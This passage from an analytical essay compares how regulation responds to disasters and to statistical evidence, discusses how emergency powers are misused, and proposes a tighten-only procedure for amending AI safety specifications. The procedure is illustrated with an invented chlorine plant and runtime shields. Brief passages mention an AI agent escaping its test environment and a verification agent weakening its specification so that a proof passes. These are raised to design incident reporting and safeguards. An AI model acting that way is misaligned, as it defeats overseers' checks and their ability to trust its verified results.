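| Radiation at work | Revised survivor study, 1986 | 13 years in Britain | Non-binding guidance | ICRP's 1990 limits became law |
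| PFOA in water | Studies of animals and people | Over 20 years | Unenforceable advisories | Limit of 4 ppt, due by 2029 |
| OpenAI's framework | Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Apparently unrevised by early December | Pauses and stricter controls | Unfinished |

Most of the visible events led to a binding change within days or months, while statistical evidence often took years to do so. But counting from the disaster makes the system look much faster than it was in the MD-11 and DBCP cases. Regulators acted within four days of the MD-11 crash, but Boeing had received its first report of the bearing fault 23 years earlier. They acted on DBCP within two months of the sperm tests, but toxicologists had published the rat experiments 16 years earlier.

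### Why statistics take so long

Suppose that n people take a medicine and none of them suffers a certain harm. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 patients without a case, the harm could still affect 1 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 patients.

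A short run of successes is therefore weak evidence of safety. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers found erosion in the seals of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and how each successful flight made the next one easier to approve. The shuttle Challenger broke apart on the programme's 25th mission. By the same formula, the 24 earlier flights ruled out only a loss rate above about 1 in 8.

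Detection is harder when the harm also occurs without the product. Suppose a disease normally strikes 1 in 10,000 people a year, and a regulator wants to know whether a medicine doubles that risk. Among 100,000 patients who take it and are followed for a year, about 10 would fall ill if the medicine is harmless and about 20 if it doubles the risk. Both numbers vary by chance, so the regulator needs a cut-off. If it raises the alarm at 16 or more cases, a harmless medicine will cause a false alarm just under 5% of the time, and the regulator will detect a harmful one 84% of the time.

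Detecting a doubling of the risk therefore takes about 100,000 patients, even if the regulator already knows the normal rate exactly. If it has to measure that rate in a comparison group, it needs roughly 200,000 people in each group. Detecting a 50% increase takes three to four times as many people as detecting a doubling. If 20,000 people a year start the medicine, it takes five years to reach the first 100,000, and detection takes longer if the harm develops slowly.

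Most of this delay disappears when the harm is otherwise very rare. Suppose acute liver failure affects one teenager in a million each year, and 1,000 teenagers receive a new treatment. The chance of two or more of them developing it by coincidence within a year is about 1 in 2 million. This is why two deaths counted so heavily against Elevidys.

### Testing the data as they arrive

A regulator that waits for data on all 100,000 patients will detect a large harm later than it could have. But testing every week, as though each test were the only one, produces too many false alarms. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, testing the accumulating data 20 times raises the overall rate to about 25%. Sequential monitoring lets analysts test repeatedly while keeping the overall rate below a chosen limit.

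A simple version compares two hypotheses after each batch of data: that the product doubles the risk, and that it has no effect. If analysts would expect μ cases by now without any effect, and they have seen c, the data are

2^c ÷ e^μ

times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. Analysts who raise the alarm only when this ratio reaches 20 will have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever raising a false one, however often they check. In the example above, they would expect 3 cases among the first 30,000 patients. Eight cases give a ratio of about 13 and nine give about 25, so the ninth would set off the alarm. If the medicine actually multiplied the risk by five, the alarm would typically come after about 13,000 patients.

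The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health care organisations, has used sequential monitoring since 2005, according to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*. Its standard method, the maximized sequential probability ratio test, uses whichever increase in risk best fits the data, rather than a size fixed in advance. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* applied sequential tests every month, comparing the rate of illness after vaccination with the normal rate.

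These tests limit false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by bad data. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial run in which the Datalink's researchers expected an older whooping cough vaccine to cause more seizures than its replacement. The data seemed to show the opposite, but recorded seizure rates had changed over time, probably because data collection had improved. Hospitals may also correct old records, whereas most sequential methods assume that data already tested will stay the same, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* recommends following up a signal with a large, well-designed study. A regulator could meanwhile use the signal to start an interim protective default.

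### Research on disasters and regulation

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden disaster that draws attention to a wider problem. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The visible damage from the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, which Birkland attributes to its less tangible effects and to an already polarised debate.

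In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) explain how attention can turn into overreaction. People judge a danger to be more likely when they can easily recall an example. Those with little information also rely on what others seem to believe, while some doubters keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Each public expression of fear makes the danger easier to recall and the next expression more likely. Activists, companies and politicians can start such a cascade deliberately.

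Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside a dump containing more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. After alarming press reports and a residents' campaign, the state agreed in 1978 to relocate 239 families, and President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 in 1980. Congress then passed the Superfund law to clean up waste sites across the country, and had allocated $13.6 billion by 1994. Kuran and Sunstein report that follow-up studies had found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

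Moving the nearest families may still have been reasonable given the evidence in 1978, when officials could not be sure that the chemicals were harmless. Public fear and spending hardly changed in response to the later studies, which is stronger evidence of overreaction. The Environmental Protection Agency had also been drafting a law before the publicity began, so the panic was not the policy's only cause. Kuran and Sunstein accept that cascades can do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. They chose their three examples to illustrate harmful cascades, so the examples cannot show how often disasters lead to overreaction.

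The book *Policy Shock* (2017) compares regulation after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. In its concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain that they mostly chose crises that led to new regulation because they wanted to study how regulation changes. They name Hurricane Katrina and American mass shootings as possible examples of crises without significant reform, and the US acid rain programme of 1990 as a reform without a crisis. Balleisen (2014) writes in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* that regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more, because governments have to work out the causes and then write and apply new rules.

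In *Reform in Real Time*, a chapter of the same book, Carrigan measured how long attention lasted after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of April 2010, which killed 11 rig workers and spilled about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Two leading newspapers published 20 articles mentioning offshore oil or gas in March and over 200 in May, but coverage was approaching its usual level by August. Congress held one hearing on offshore regulation in the 14 years before 2010, 13 in 2010 and 3 in 2012. In March 2011 Americans favoured economic growth over environmental protection by 18 percentage points, slightly more than before the spill.

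The government broke up the agency that regulated offshore drilling, but Carrigan found that this hardly changed how its staff worked together. He argues that such a symbolic response can be useful because it avoids locking in policies that the public will not want once the shock has passed. This argument is sensible when the disaster has taught people little about the risk. But if they had underestimated the risk beforehand, a return to their old preferences is a poor reason to leave the rules unchanged.

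Newer studies compare larger numbers of disasters. *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?* (Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold, 2024) examines 13 major floods in Switzerland between 1848 and 2020. The floods of 1868, 1987 and 2005 helped change the basic approach to flood protection. They were the three most expensive, and organised groups or individuals were already pressing for change. Deaths and media coverage mattered less. A flood in 1910 killed 27 people but led to only minor revisions, while the 1987 flood helped change policy with little press coverage.

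*Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022) compared the precautions that cities reported in 2018 and 2019 with disasters in their regions over the preceding five years. The number and severity of disasters had only a limited effect on these precautions overall. Cities in regions with more disasters took fewer precautions against other types of hazard, such as heatwaves in a place that had recently flooded. This correlation is based on what cities chose to report, but it suggests that disasters can narrow attention as well as increase it.

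### Testing the common view

A disaster reliably creates pressure to act, but officials can satisfy that pressure with a fix that is too narrow or mostly symbolic. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA quickly added a crew procedure, but this was too little because it left the aircraft's software unchanged. After Deepwater Horizon, the most dramatic reform changed little in practice. Love Canal and PFOA fit the common assumption that disasters cause overreaction and statistics cause delay, but many other cases do not.

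Statistics can also lead to fast, and sometimes excessive, action. Rat experiments brought a saccharin warning within a year because the Delaney Clause obliged the FDA to act, although the tumours turned out to have little relevance to people. Merck withdrew Vioxx seven days after the monitoring board of its placebo trial raised the alarm, as the comparison with a placebo made the result hard to dispute. The earlier Vioxx trial had no placebo group, so experts could argue about what its results meant, and the label took 22 months to change.

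### The triggers AI is likely to supply

AI hazards have already produced both kinds of evidence. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applied them to ten cases. Five cases qualified for an international response, two qualified for a lower-level alert and three were discarded. The rules worked well for sudden, severe incidents with a clear cause, such as a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign that used AI.

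Harms that accumulate from many small incidents were harder to handle. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour, but no single image would have met the threshold for severe harm. Assessors could detect the problem only because the rules let them group incidents with the same cause. The incident definitions in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 have no working procedure for grouping incidents, although EU financial regulation already requires banks to combine related computer failures.

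Gomez and colleagues also cite, as evidence of harm across a large population, OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. But the figure alone does not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because some people in any group that size would show the same signs. Researchers need a normal rate for comparison, as they do when studying a medicine's side effects. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers agree on categories of harm, monitor them continuously and escalate when their rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. Sequential tests would suit this monitoring well.

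AI developers could collect such statistics much faster than drug regulators, since a popular chatbot can hold 100,000 conversations in minutes. But developers often cannot see the harm, for example when a user becomes ill or builds a weapon. They also replace their models every few months, so a good record for one model is weaker evidence about the next. Barkett and colleagues warn that companies may nevertheless treat each uneventful release as proof that the next will be safe. They base this warning on three famous disasters and acknowledge that these cases cannot show how often this reasoning leads to disaster.

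For catastrophic risks, waiting for a disaster or for harmful cases to accumulate would be unacceptable. Regulators in other fields count warning signs instead. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) notes that US biosafety rules treat any escape of an organism from containment as an incident, even if nobody came close to falling ill. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI agent escapes its test environment once in 1,000 runs and that 1 escape in 100 causes serious damage. A developer that counts escapes will see about 20 in 20,000 runs, but would probably see nothing if it counted only serious damage.

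Reporting systems collect these warning signs only if their definition of an incident includes them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database includes cases in which AI nearly caused harm, whereas recent laws tend to use narrower categories based on harm. Gomez and colleagues would require reports of a few events even without confirmed harm, including the theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control. They cite as precedent the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

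## How emergency powers are misused or left unused

After a trigger has started a revision, officials can still misuse the power that lets them act quickly, or fail to use it at all. The earlier cases include an example of each of these four failures:

- Using the power without an emergency. OSHA based its 1977 emergency limit on benzene partly on a misread document.
- Keeping a temporary rule after the reason for it has gone. Congress left the cancer warning on saccharin in place after scientists had explained the tumours in rats.
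- Using safety to harm a competitor. Australia banned Canadian salmon but imported bait fish that posed at least as great a disease risk.
- Failing to use the power when people need it. OSHA never issued an emergency standard for diacetyl, the popcorn flavouring linked to lung disease.

### Rules issued without prior comment

The best figures on how often officials use a fast track concern the good cause exception, which lets US agencies issue a rule without first proposing it. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) uses a random sample of 1,338 final rules from 2003 to 2010. Agencies skipped the proposal for about 35% of major rules (mostly those with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year) and about 44% of other rules. Among the rules issued without a proposal, agencies cited good cause for 77% of the major ones and 61% of the others.

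Of the 92 major rules in the sample that relied on good cause, agencies described only 19 as a response to an emergency. They more often cited a legal deadline (36 rules) or a law that had already fixed the rule's content (31). This is not necessarily abuse, since consultation achieves little when Congress has left the agency nothing to decide. GAO did not judge whether the agencies' reasons were valid.

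Agencies invited comments on 77 major rules after issuing them, but by June 2012 had published no follow-up to 26 of them. One of the 26, which defined a "pre-existing condition" for health insurance, had drawn 4,627 comments. Agencies followed up on the other 51 and changed the text of 31 of those, most often because of the comments. If the 26 rules without follow-up needed changes equally often, about 16 of them kept provisions that agencies would have corrected. The true number may be lower, because agencies have more reason to return to a rule they know is faulty.

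GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counts 116 major interim rules that agencies issued between January 2013 and January 2025 without first proposing them. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of them. Including a few similar rules, agencies issued no more than 10 a year before the pandemic, 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021. The number then returned to its earlier range. This suggests that agencies skipped the proposal step more often because of a real emergency and did not make a habit of it.

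Agencies never replaced 64 of the 116 pandemic interim rules with final ones. Some may have needed no replacement, since 30 of the 116 governed a loan programme that has since closed. Agencies estimated costs and benefits for only a third of the pandemic rules, compared with 93% of the interim rules issued before the pandemic.

### Using the exception to loosen limits

*Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) cites a Union of Concerned Scientists count showing that agencies skipped notice and comment for about 31% of final rules between 20 January and 31 July 2025. That share is no higher than GAO's estimates for 2003 to 2010, although the two counts may not be comparable. The more important change is that the administration has often skipped notice and comment to delay or repeal protections.

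In July 2025 EPA postponed emissions deadlines for oil and gas producers, steelworks and coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking, without first taking public comment. It called the coke oven deadlines infeasible. Later that year it withdrew the coke oven delay because it no longer believed companies faced significant immediate difficulties. President Trump then exempted all the coke ovens for two years anyway, under a separate power that requires the necessary technology to be unavailable and the exemption to serve national security. EPA's abandonment of its reason for the coke oven delay is strong evidence that it skipped public comment without an emergency.

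Courts have struggled to penalise such use. EPA took comments on the steelworks delay after issuing it, and published a final rule five months later. In July 2026 a federal appeals court dismissed the challenge to the interim rule, saying it could offer no meaningful relief even if EPA had lacked good cause. Coghlan (2025), in *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, notes that courts are generally less likely to strike down a rule once the agency has taken comments and published a final rule. An agency can therefore use an unjustified emergency rule to gain months of delay with little legal risk.

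The White House has also told agencies to use the exception to repeal rules they consider unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *OIRA Urges Agencies to Invoke APA Good-Cause Exception for Unlawful Rules* defends this, particularly where opponents of a repeal could offer only legal arguments. Hart-Curran and Kranz reply that an agency with a new reading of the law usually still has to choose between repealing a rule and amending it, and that comments inform the choice. They found that few agencies had used the argument so far. In October 2025 the White House complained in a memo that agencies were not "fully maximizing their energy" on these repeals, according to the National Law Review.

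### Ackerman's rising majority

Governments can also declare a state of emergency for a whole country, which usually gives the executive more power and limits citizens' rights. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali classify 115 of 853 declarations, or 13%, as unlawful. Unlawful declarations were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and more common under autocrats. The 13% figure does not measure how many declarations were needless, because a government can follow every rule without having a good reason, or break one in a real crisis.

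A time limit does little if the same majority can keep renewing the emergency. Israel's emergencies lapse after a year unless parliament renews them by a simple majority, and as of 2004 the country had been in a state of emergency since its creation. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) proposes making each renewal harder than the last.

Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, was writing about the aftermath of terrorist attacks, when the police might detain many innocent people on suspicion. Under his plan, the executive could act alone for a week, or for two weeks if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority of legislators could then extend the emergency for two or three months. A further two-month extension would require 60% of the votes, the next two-month extension 70%, and every later extension 80%. After six or seven months, just over a fifth of the legislators could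 end the emergency by voting against an extension.

The executive would know it would soon need opposition votes, which would give it a reason to use its powers mildly. The opposition would hold most seats on the oversight committees, which would see every document. Legislators who had supported the emergency at the height of the panic could later vote to end it without looking weak.

South Africa requires a 60% vote in parliament for later renewals of an emergency, but in 1999 its ruling party won 266 of the 400 seats, enough to renew one without other parties' votes. Poland limits an emergency to 90 days, with a single extension of 60 days. Ackerman considers a fixed limit dangerous because a government that still faced a real emergency on day 151 would be tempted to break the law.

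In *Self-Defeating Proposals*, Vermeule (2006) objects that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his own remedy. For instance, if politicians exploit panic to pass repressive laws, it is unclear why they would agree to restrain themselves. Ackerman thought a constitutional amendment had no chance in the United States and suggested an ordinary law instead, but a frightened legislature could repeal it. In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) criticise talk of leaving the Constitution behind in times of danger.

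The plan would also need changes to suit safety limits. Ackerman would allow an emergency only after an actual attack, because security services always report threats and outsiders cannot check them. For a newly discovered hazard, the equivalent would be waiting for the first victims. The rising majority works only if a real emergency remains obvious to 80% of legislators. Legislators seldom agree that widely on evidence about a slow-acting carcinogen, so a minority with factories in their districts could end a rule that was still saving lives.

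### What emergency powers do in disasters

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters*, find that disasters kill more people where the constitution gives the executive more power during an emergency. Their data cover up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, in years when a disaster affected at least one person in 1,000. They scored each constitution on how easily the executive can declare an emergency and which powers it gains by doing so, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press. They controlled for the number of people affected, national income and the type of government.

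The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the link between emergency powers and deaths. The ease of declaring an emergency had no clear overall effect on deaths, although there were signs that earthquakes and floods killed more people in countries where it was easy to declare an emergency.

Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that governments exploit disasters for other purposes. But they also found that declaring an emergency made no measurable difference, which makes this conclusion less certain. If the extra powers themselves caused deaths, the effect should appear mainly when governments could use them. Countries that write sweeping powers into their constitutions may also be worse at disaster relief for other reasons. Since the study concerns powers such as censorship, it is weak evidence about a regulator that can only ground an aircraft or restrict a drug.

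### What each check costs in speed

| Check | Delay before officials can act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separating who declares from who acts | Days to months, unless the second body can confirm afterwards | Fails if both have the same interests |
| Requiring reasons | Hours for a short statement, months for a full record | Officials can find plausible reasons for a bad rule |
| Narrow scope | None if the cause is known | May leave out part of the hazard |
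| Automatic expiry | None | May end a rule that people still need |
| Later review by a court or panel | None | The harm may be done before the ruling |
| Compensation | None | May discourage officials from acting |

The Roman Republic separated the role of declaring an emergency from that of using emergency powers, without losing much speed. The Senate could ask the consuls, Rome's two chief executives, to appoint a dictator for up to six months, but a consul could not choose himself. Declaring an emergency therefore meant giving up power, so consuls had good reason not to do it needlessly. According to Ackerman, Rome had about 90 dictators in 300 years, and none stayed past his term. Anthropic's draft blocking order would be slower, because officials would have to persuade a court before they could stop a model.

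A short statement of reasons takes little effort to write and lets people check the decision later. EPA's reversal on coke ovens was easy to spot because the agency had published its reasons both times. Keeping the scope narrow may mean waiting for a diagnosis, which took weeks for the A320.

Automatic expiry and later review let officials act at once. Expiry works well if the agency can finish a permanent rule before the emergency rule expires, which OSHA could do in the 1970s but cannot do now. Later review deters misuse only if its remedy still applies after the agency issues its next rule.

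Compensation makes a government consider the people harmed by its precautions. Ackerman wants it for innocent detainees, and Canada's Emergencies Act requires it for people injured by emergency measures. It would also discourage disguised protectionism, since a government that had to pay foreign exporters would gain less from shutting them out.

Who pays the compensation affects how readily a regulator uses its emergency powers. If the regulator in the earlier example had to pay the interim rule's £12 million a month from its own budget, it might never act, because it would receive none of the benefit. Paying from general taxation avoids this problem but gives the regulator less reason to be careful.

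### How strict checks lead to inaction

Any check that stops bad emergency rules will also stop some good ones. Suppose that 10 of 100 proposed rules address real hazards, and that each check independently approves 90% of those and 50% of the rest. In the earlier example, missing a real hazard cost £188 million a month and a false alarm cost £12 million. With those costs, the monthly cost of errors is:

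- £1,080 million with no checks, all from false alarms
- £627 million with two checks
- £804 million with five checks, almost all from missed hazards

Five checks stop 97% of the unnecessary rules but also 41% of the necessary ones. The approval rates are invented, and the calculation leaves out the time each check takes, which would be another reason to have fewer.

A single check can have the same effect if it requires too much proof. If a court requires the hazard to be more likely than not, the regulator in the example cannot act on a probability of 40%, even though the break-even probability is only 6%. At 40%, waiting costs an expected £68 million a month more than acting.

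Defeats in court also discourage officials from using emergency powers, as happened at OSHA after courts blocked several of its early emergency standards. Preparing such a rule takes months of work, and a judge may strike it down, while a decision to do nothing is much harder to challenge.

In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) find that national governments declare emergencies more often where they face fewer obstacles to doing so. Their data cannot show how often a declaration was needed but not made. In an earlier study with the same title, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) found that large natural disasters were more likely to lead to a declaration where the legislature had more powers, so involving legislators does not always discourage action.

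Some governments break strict rules on declaring emergencies. Bjørnskov and colleagues studied 97 emergencies declared in response to domestic events and found that unlawful ones were more likely in countries with two legislative chambers. This may be because a second chamber makes it harder to declare an emergency lawfully.

Proposals to prevent misuse of the good cause exception carry a similar risk. A report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) suggests defining the exception's key terms, inviting comments whenever agencies use it, and avoiding it for major rules. Defining terms and inviting comments would take little time. But avoiding the exception for major rules would make it hardest to use in the largest emergencies, because a rule that deals with a national crisis will nearly always be major. GAO counted 41 major pandemic rules for which agencies relied on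 good cause.

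## Amending a formal AI safety specification in an emergency

In the earlier cases, the emergency rules were for people to follow, and people could ask for an exception or point out that a rule was impossible to follow. A machine enforces a formal specification exactly as written, so anyone who amends the specification in a hurry has to work out beforehand what the machine will do if it cannot comply.

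In an invented water plant, an AI system decides how much chlorine to add. Its specification, S, requires a dose between 0.5 and 4 milligrams per litre (mg/L). The lower limit protects people from microbes, and the upper limit protects them from the chlorine itself. The upper limit is realistic, since the Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Maximum Residual Disinfectant Levels (MRDLs)* gives the same maximum for chlorine left in treated water. A new study then suggests that a harmful by-product forms at doses above 2 mg/L, so officials add an interim restriction, R, which caps the dose at 2 mg/L.

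### What a restriction guarantees

The amended specification is the conjunction of the two conditions:

S ∧ R, or "S and R".

A behaviour satisfies "S and R" only if it satisfies both S and R, so S already allowed everything that "S and R" allows. In the plant, the permitted range shrinks from 0.5–4 to 0.5–2. Officials who can only add conditions could never permit a dose of 5.

Many specifications have the form "if A holds, the system must do B". Adding a condition to B tightens the specification, but adding one to A loosens it. Suppose the rule is "when the sensor is working, keep the dose below 4". If somebody inserts "and the water is below 20 °C" after "working", the rule no longer limits the dose when the water is 20 °C or warmer. An emergency power that permits only tightening therefore needs an automatic check that the new specification implies the old one. *Modern Software Engineering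 with Verification Agents* (2026) warns that an AI agent might subtly weaken a specification to get a difficult proof through. It recommends locking the specification files while the agent works and testing for proofs that succeed only because the specification requires nothing.

A proof that the system meets S does not show that it meets R. For example, a controller that always doses 3 mg/L satisfies the old specification but violates the new one. If nobody changes the controller, the old proof still holds and the verifier only has to check R. If engineers retrain the controller to obey the cap, the old proof no longer applies and the verifier must check both S and R.

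Engineers can avoid retraining by adding a shield, a verified program that checks each action an AI system proposes and overrides the unsafe ones. If the controller requests a dose of 3, the shield changes it to 2. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes enforcement tools that can also delay an action or insert a missing one. Checking at run time suits AI agents that plan as they go, because nobody can verify a plan before it exists (*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, 2026).

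A restriction can also leave the system with no workable behaviour. If R capped the dose at 0.4, no dose would satisfy both conditions. Conflicts are harder to spot when they lie several steps ahead. For example, a vehicle that cannot stop or reverse might be approaching a tunnel with two exits. If one restriction closes the left exit, the vehicle can still leave by the right, but if a second restriction closes the right exit too, the vehicle must not enter the tunnel. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) handles this by keeping only the actions that every shield accepts, then repeatedly deleting any that could lead to a dead end. The paper calls a controller "nonblocking" if it never runs out of permitted actions.

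### The heatwave

Warm weather now raises the dose needed to control microbes to 2.3 mg/L. The interim restriction allows at most 2 mg/L, so no dose meets both requirements.

The verifier would not detect this conflict. S still gives the lower limit as 0.5, so a dose of 2 satisfies "S and R", and the plant would supply under-disinfected water with a valid proof of safety. The fault is in S, whose fixed lower limit was right for cool weather. If S had required at least m(T), the dose needed at temperature T, the verifier would have found that no dose satisfies both S and R. Raising the lower limit is also a tightening, because it permits fewer doses, so two justified tightenings can together rule out every dose.

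The designers could have predicted the conflict. According to *Assessing the Health Impact of Disinfection Byproducts in Drinking Water*, plants need more disinfectant in summer because it runs out faster in warm water, but warmth also speeds up the reactions that form by-products. The same hot week is therefore a reason both to raise the minimum and to lower the maximum. The invented jump to 2.3 exaggerates the effect of temperature alone. In laboratory tests of pipe materials, *Evaluating DBP Formation in Chlorinated Drinking Water* found that chlorine consumption was on average 22% higher at 25 °C than at 21 °C.

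The operators have several options:

- keep the dose at 2 and tell people to boil their water
- raise the dose to 2.3 and accept more of the suspected by-product
- remove more organic matter before adding chlorine, or use another disinfectant, if the plant has the equipment
- shut the plant down

Shutting down is not always safe. If only the chlorine pump stops, the dose falls to zero, which breaks S and leaves the microbes alive. If the whole plant stops, homes, hospitals and fire crews run out of water once the storage tanks are empty. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about a self-driving car, whose controller nobody can safely disable while the car is in use. They propose a trustworthy backup, with its own smaller core specification, that can bring the system to a safe state. In the plant, the backup might be a simple pump that operators set by hand. Engineers would need to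 check it against R as well, since a backup that doses 3 would undo the restriction.

Raising the chlorine dose is probably the best choice if the plant has no other treatment. *Chlorine in water disinfection* (Galal-Gorchev, 1996) estimates that microbes in drinking water pose a risk several orders of magnitude greater than chlorination by-products do, and concludes that efforts to control by-products must not compromise protection against microbes.

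Some invented figures show how this works for the plant. Over a two-week hot spell in a town of 100,000, a dose of 2 lets microbes make 1 person in 1,000 ill, or 100 people. If the new study is right, a dose of 2.3 causes cancer in 1 person in 100,000. The study has a 10% chance of being right, so the expected number of cancers is 0.1. Even if one cancer counts as much as 100 stomach infections, the higher dose does a tenth as much harm as the lower one.

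US regulations contain an exception for conflicts of this kind. The rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 40.141.130 General requirements*, lets suppliers raise chlorine above the maximum, to the level and for the time "necessary to protect public health" from a specific microbial contamination problem. Its non-exhaustive list of examples includes broken pipes and storm run-off but not hot weather. The exception does not cover chlorine dioxide, a different disinfectant.

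Officials with a tighten-only power could not add such an exception during the heatwave, though they could withdraw R altogether. It is better to write the exception into R from the start. For example, R could cap the dose at whichever is higher, 2 or a little more than the microbes require:

max(2, m(T) + 0.2).

In cool weather the cap is 2. When m(T) reaches 2.3, the cap rises to 2.5, which leaves the pump a range of 0.2. S still applies, so the dose can never exceed 4, and the amended specification permits nothing that S prohibited.

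### Preparing restrictions before they are needed

Twenty possible restrictions form more than a million combinations, too many to prepare a shield for each. Corsi and colleagues compute one shield for each restriction in advance and combine the relevant ones when needed. They tested this on a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. Preparation took a few minutes, and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a shield from scratch. The method covers only restrictions that somebody listed in advance and expressed in quantities the world model contains. It would not have helped with the noisy toy, because that model had no variable for loudness.

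Even a restriction that engineers have checked may be impossible to obey when it takes effect. If the plant is dosing 3.5 mg/L when R takes effect and can change the dose by only 0.2 mg/L per hour, it needs seven and a half hours to reach 2 mg/L. R therefore needs a transition rule, such as reducing the dose as fast as the equipment safely allows. Corsi and colleagues have their robot treat everything beyond the range of its sensors as unsafe, so that it always has a safe move when it discovers a new obstacle. A plant could similarly always stay well inside its limits, but it would lose some flexibility even in years without an emergency.

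Unfinished work can cause another conflict. Suppose S requires a dose of 3 for 24 hours after a pipe repair, and R is added ten hours in. Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger (2021), in *Live Synthesis*, require the new version of a running system to complete whatever the old version left unfinished. Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, judges each obligation by the version in force when it arose, so a later amendment cannot turn a success into a failure. Under either approach, the plant would keep the dose at 3 for the remaining 14 hours. Since a conjunction cannot cancel an old obligation, R would have to exempt this dosing until the 24 hours end. Otherwise, no permitted dose would remain.

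### An amendment procedure

These papers mostly explain how to change a specification correctly. The procedure in the table also covers who may order a change, on what evidence and for how long. Those parts are inferences from the regulatory cases, and the figures are only illustrative.

| Step | Rule for the chlorine plant | Supporting case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The operator or developer may restrict its own system, and the water regulator may restrict any system | Boeing judged early MD-11 bearing failures "not a safety issue" |
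| Evidence | One sound study of a named hazard, with a probability of harm above the break-even point | The WTO's 2008 hormones ruling, and Panama's unexplained ban on bananas |
| Available restrictions | Caps that engineers have already checked at every temperature the plant may face | The return to a known computer version on the A320 |
| Outside their reach | Protection against microbes, manual control, safety records, research and the review itself | Elevidys, which the FDA restored for boys who could still walk |
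| Review | A separate body decides within 14 days and publishes its reasons | The first 737 MAX directive, which had no review date |
| Ending | A study of a size fixed in advance, including hot days, finds no harm | The varenicline trial |

If several organisations can each trigger a restriction, it is harder for one of them to ignore the evidence. Each would use a break-even probability agreed in advance, such as the 6% in the earlier example, instead of deciding during the emergency what "cannot rule out" means. If no prepared restriction fits the hazard, the plant would switch to its backup while engineers wrote a new one, much as the FAA grounded the MD-11 before anyone had a repair.

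*The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) describes how to divide the technical work among separate teams of people or software, which look for failures, confirm them, rank them and prepare corrections. Each correction has a signature and a version number, reaches systems in stages, and can be reversed. The corrections change a safety component outside the AI system, so the system itself does not need retraining.

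Malomgré and Simoens demonstrated this method on an assistant that drafts replies to patients. At first, the safety component allowed 6 of 15 test replies and sent the other 9 to human reviewers. After two updates, it allowed 9, blocked 6 and sent none for review. The test shows that the process can run, but it doesn't establish that the medical judgements are sound. Under an emergency procedure, the six new blocks could take effect at once because they tighten the rules, while the three new permissions should go through ordinary review because they loosen them.

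The list of things a restriction cannot affect resembles Lanotte's "protected core", which no revision may change. In his design, an AI component may propose revisions, but a separate program decides whether to activate them. He warns that putting too much in the core makes revision impossible. If the plant's core fixed the minimum dose at 2.5, officials could never cap the dose at 2, whatever they learned about the by-product. The core should therefore protect the purpose, safe disinfection, and leave the minimum dose to be calculated from the temperature.

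Somebody also has to decide what happens if the reviewers miss their deadline. Under an ordinary expiry clause, the restriction lapses. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the reverse for AI systems, which could run for a limited period and then shut down or enter a safe mode unless the verifier approves them again. The better default depends on which mistake does more harm. In the earlier example, missing a real hazard did far more harm than a false alarm, so the restriction should continue. The reviewers should still face consequences for the delay, such as having to explain it in public every week.

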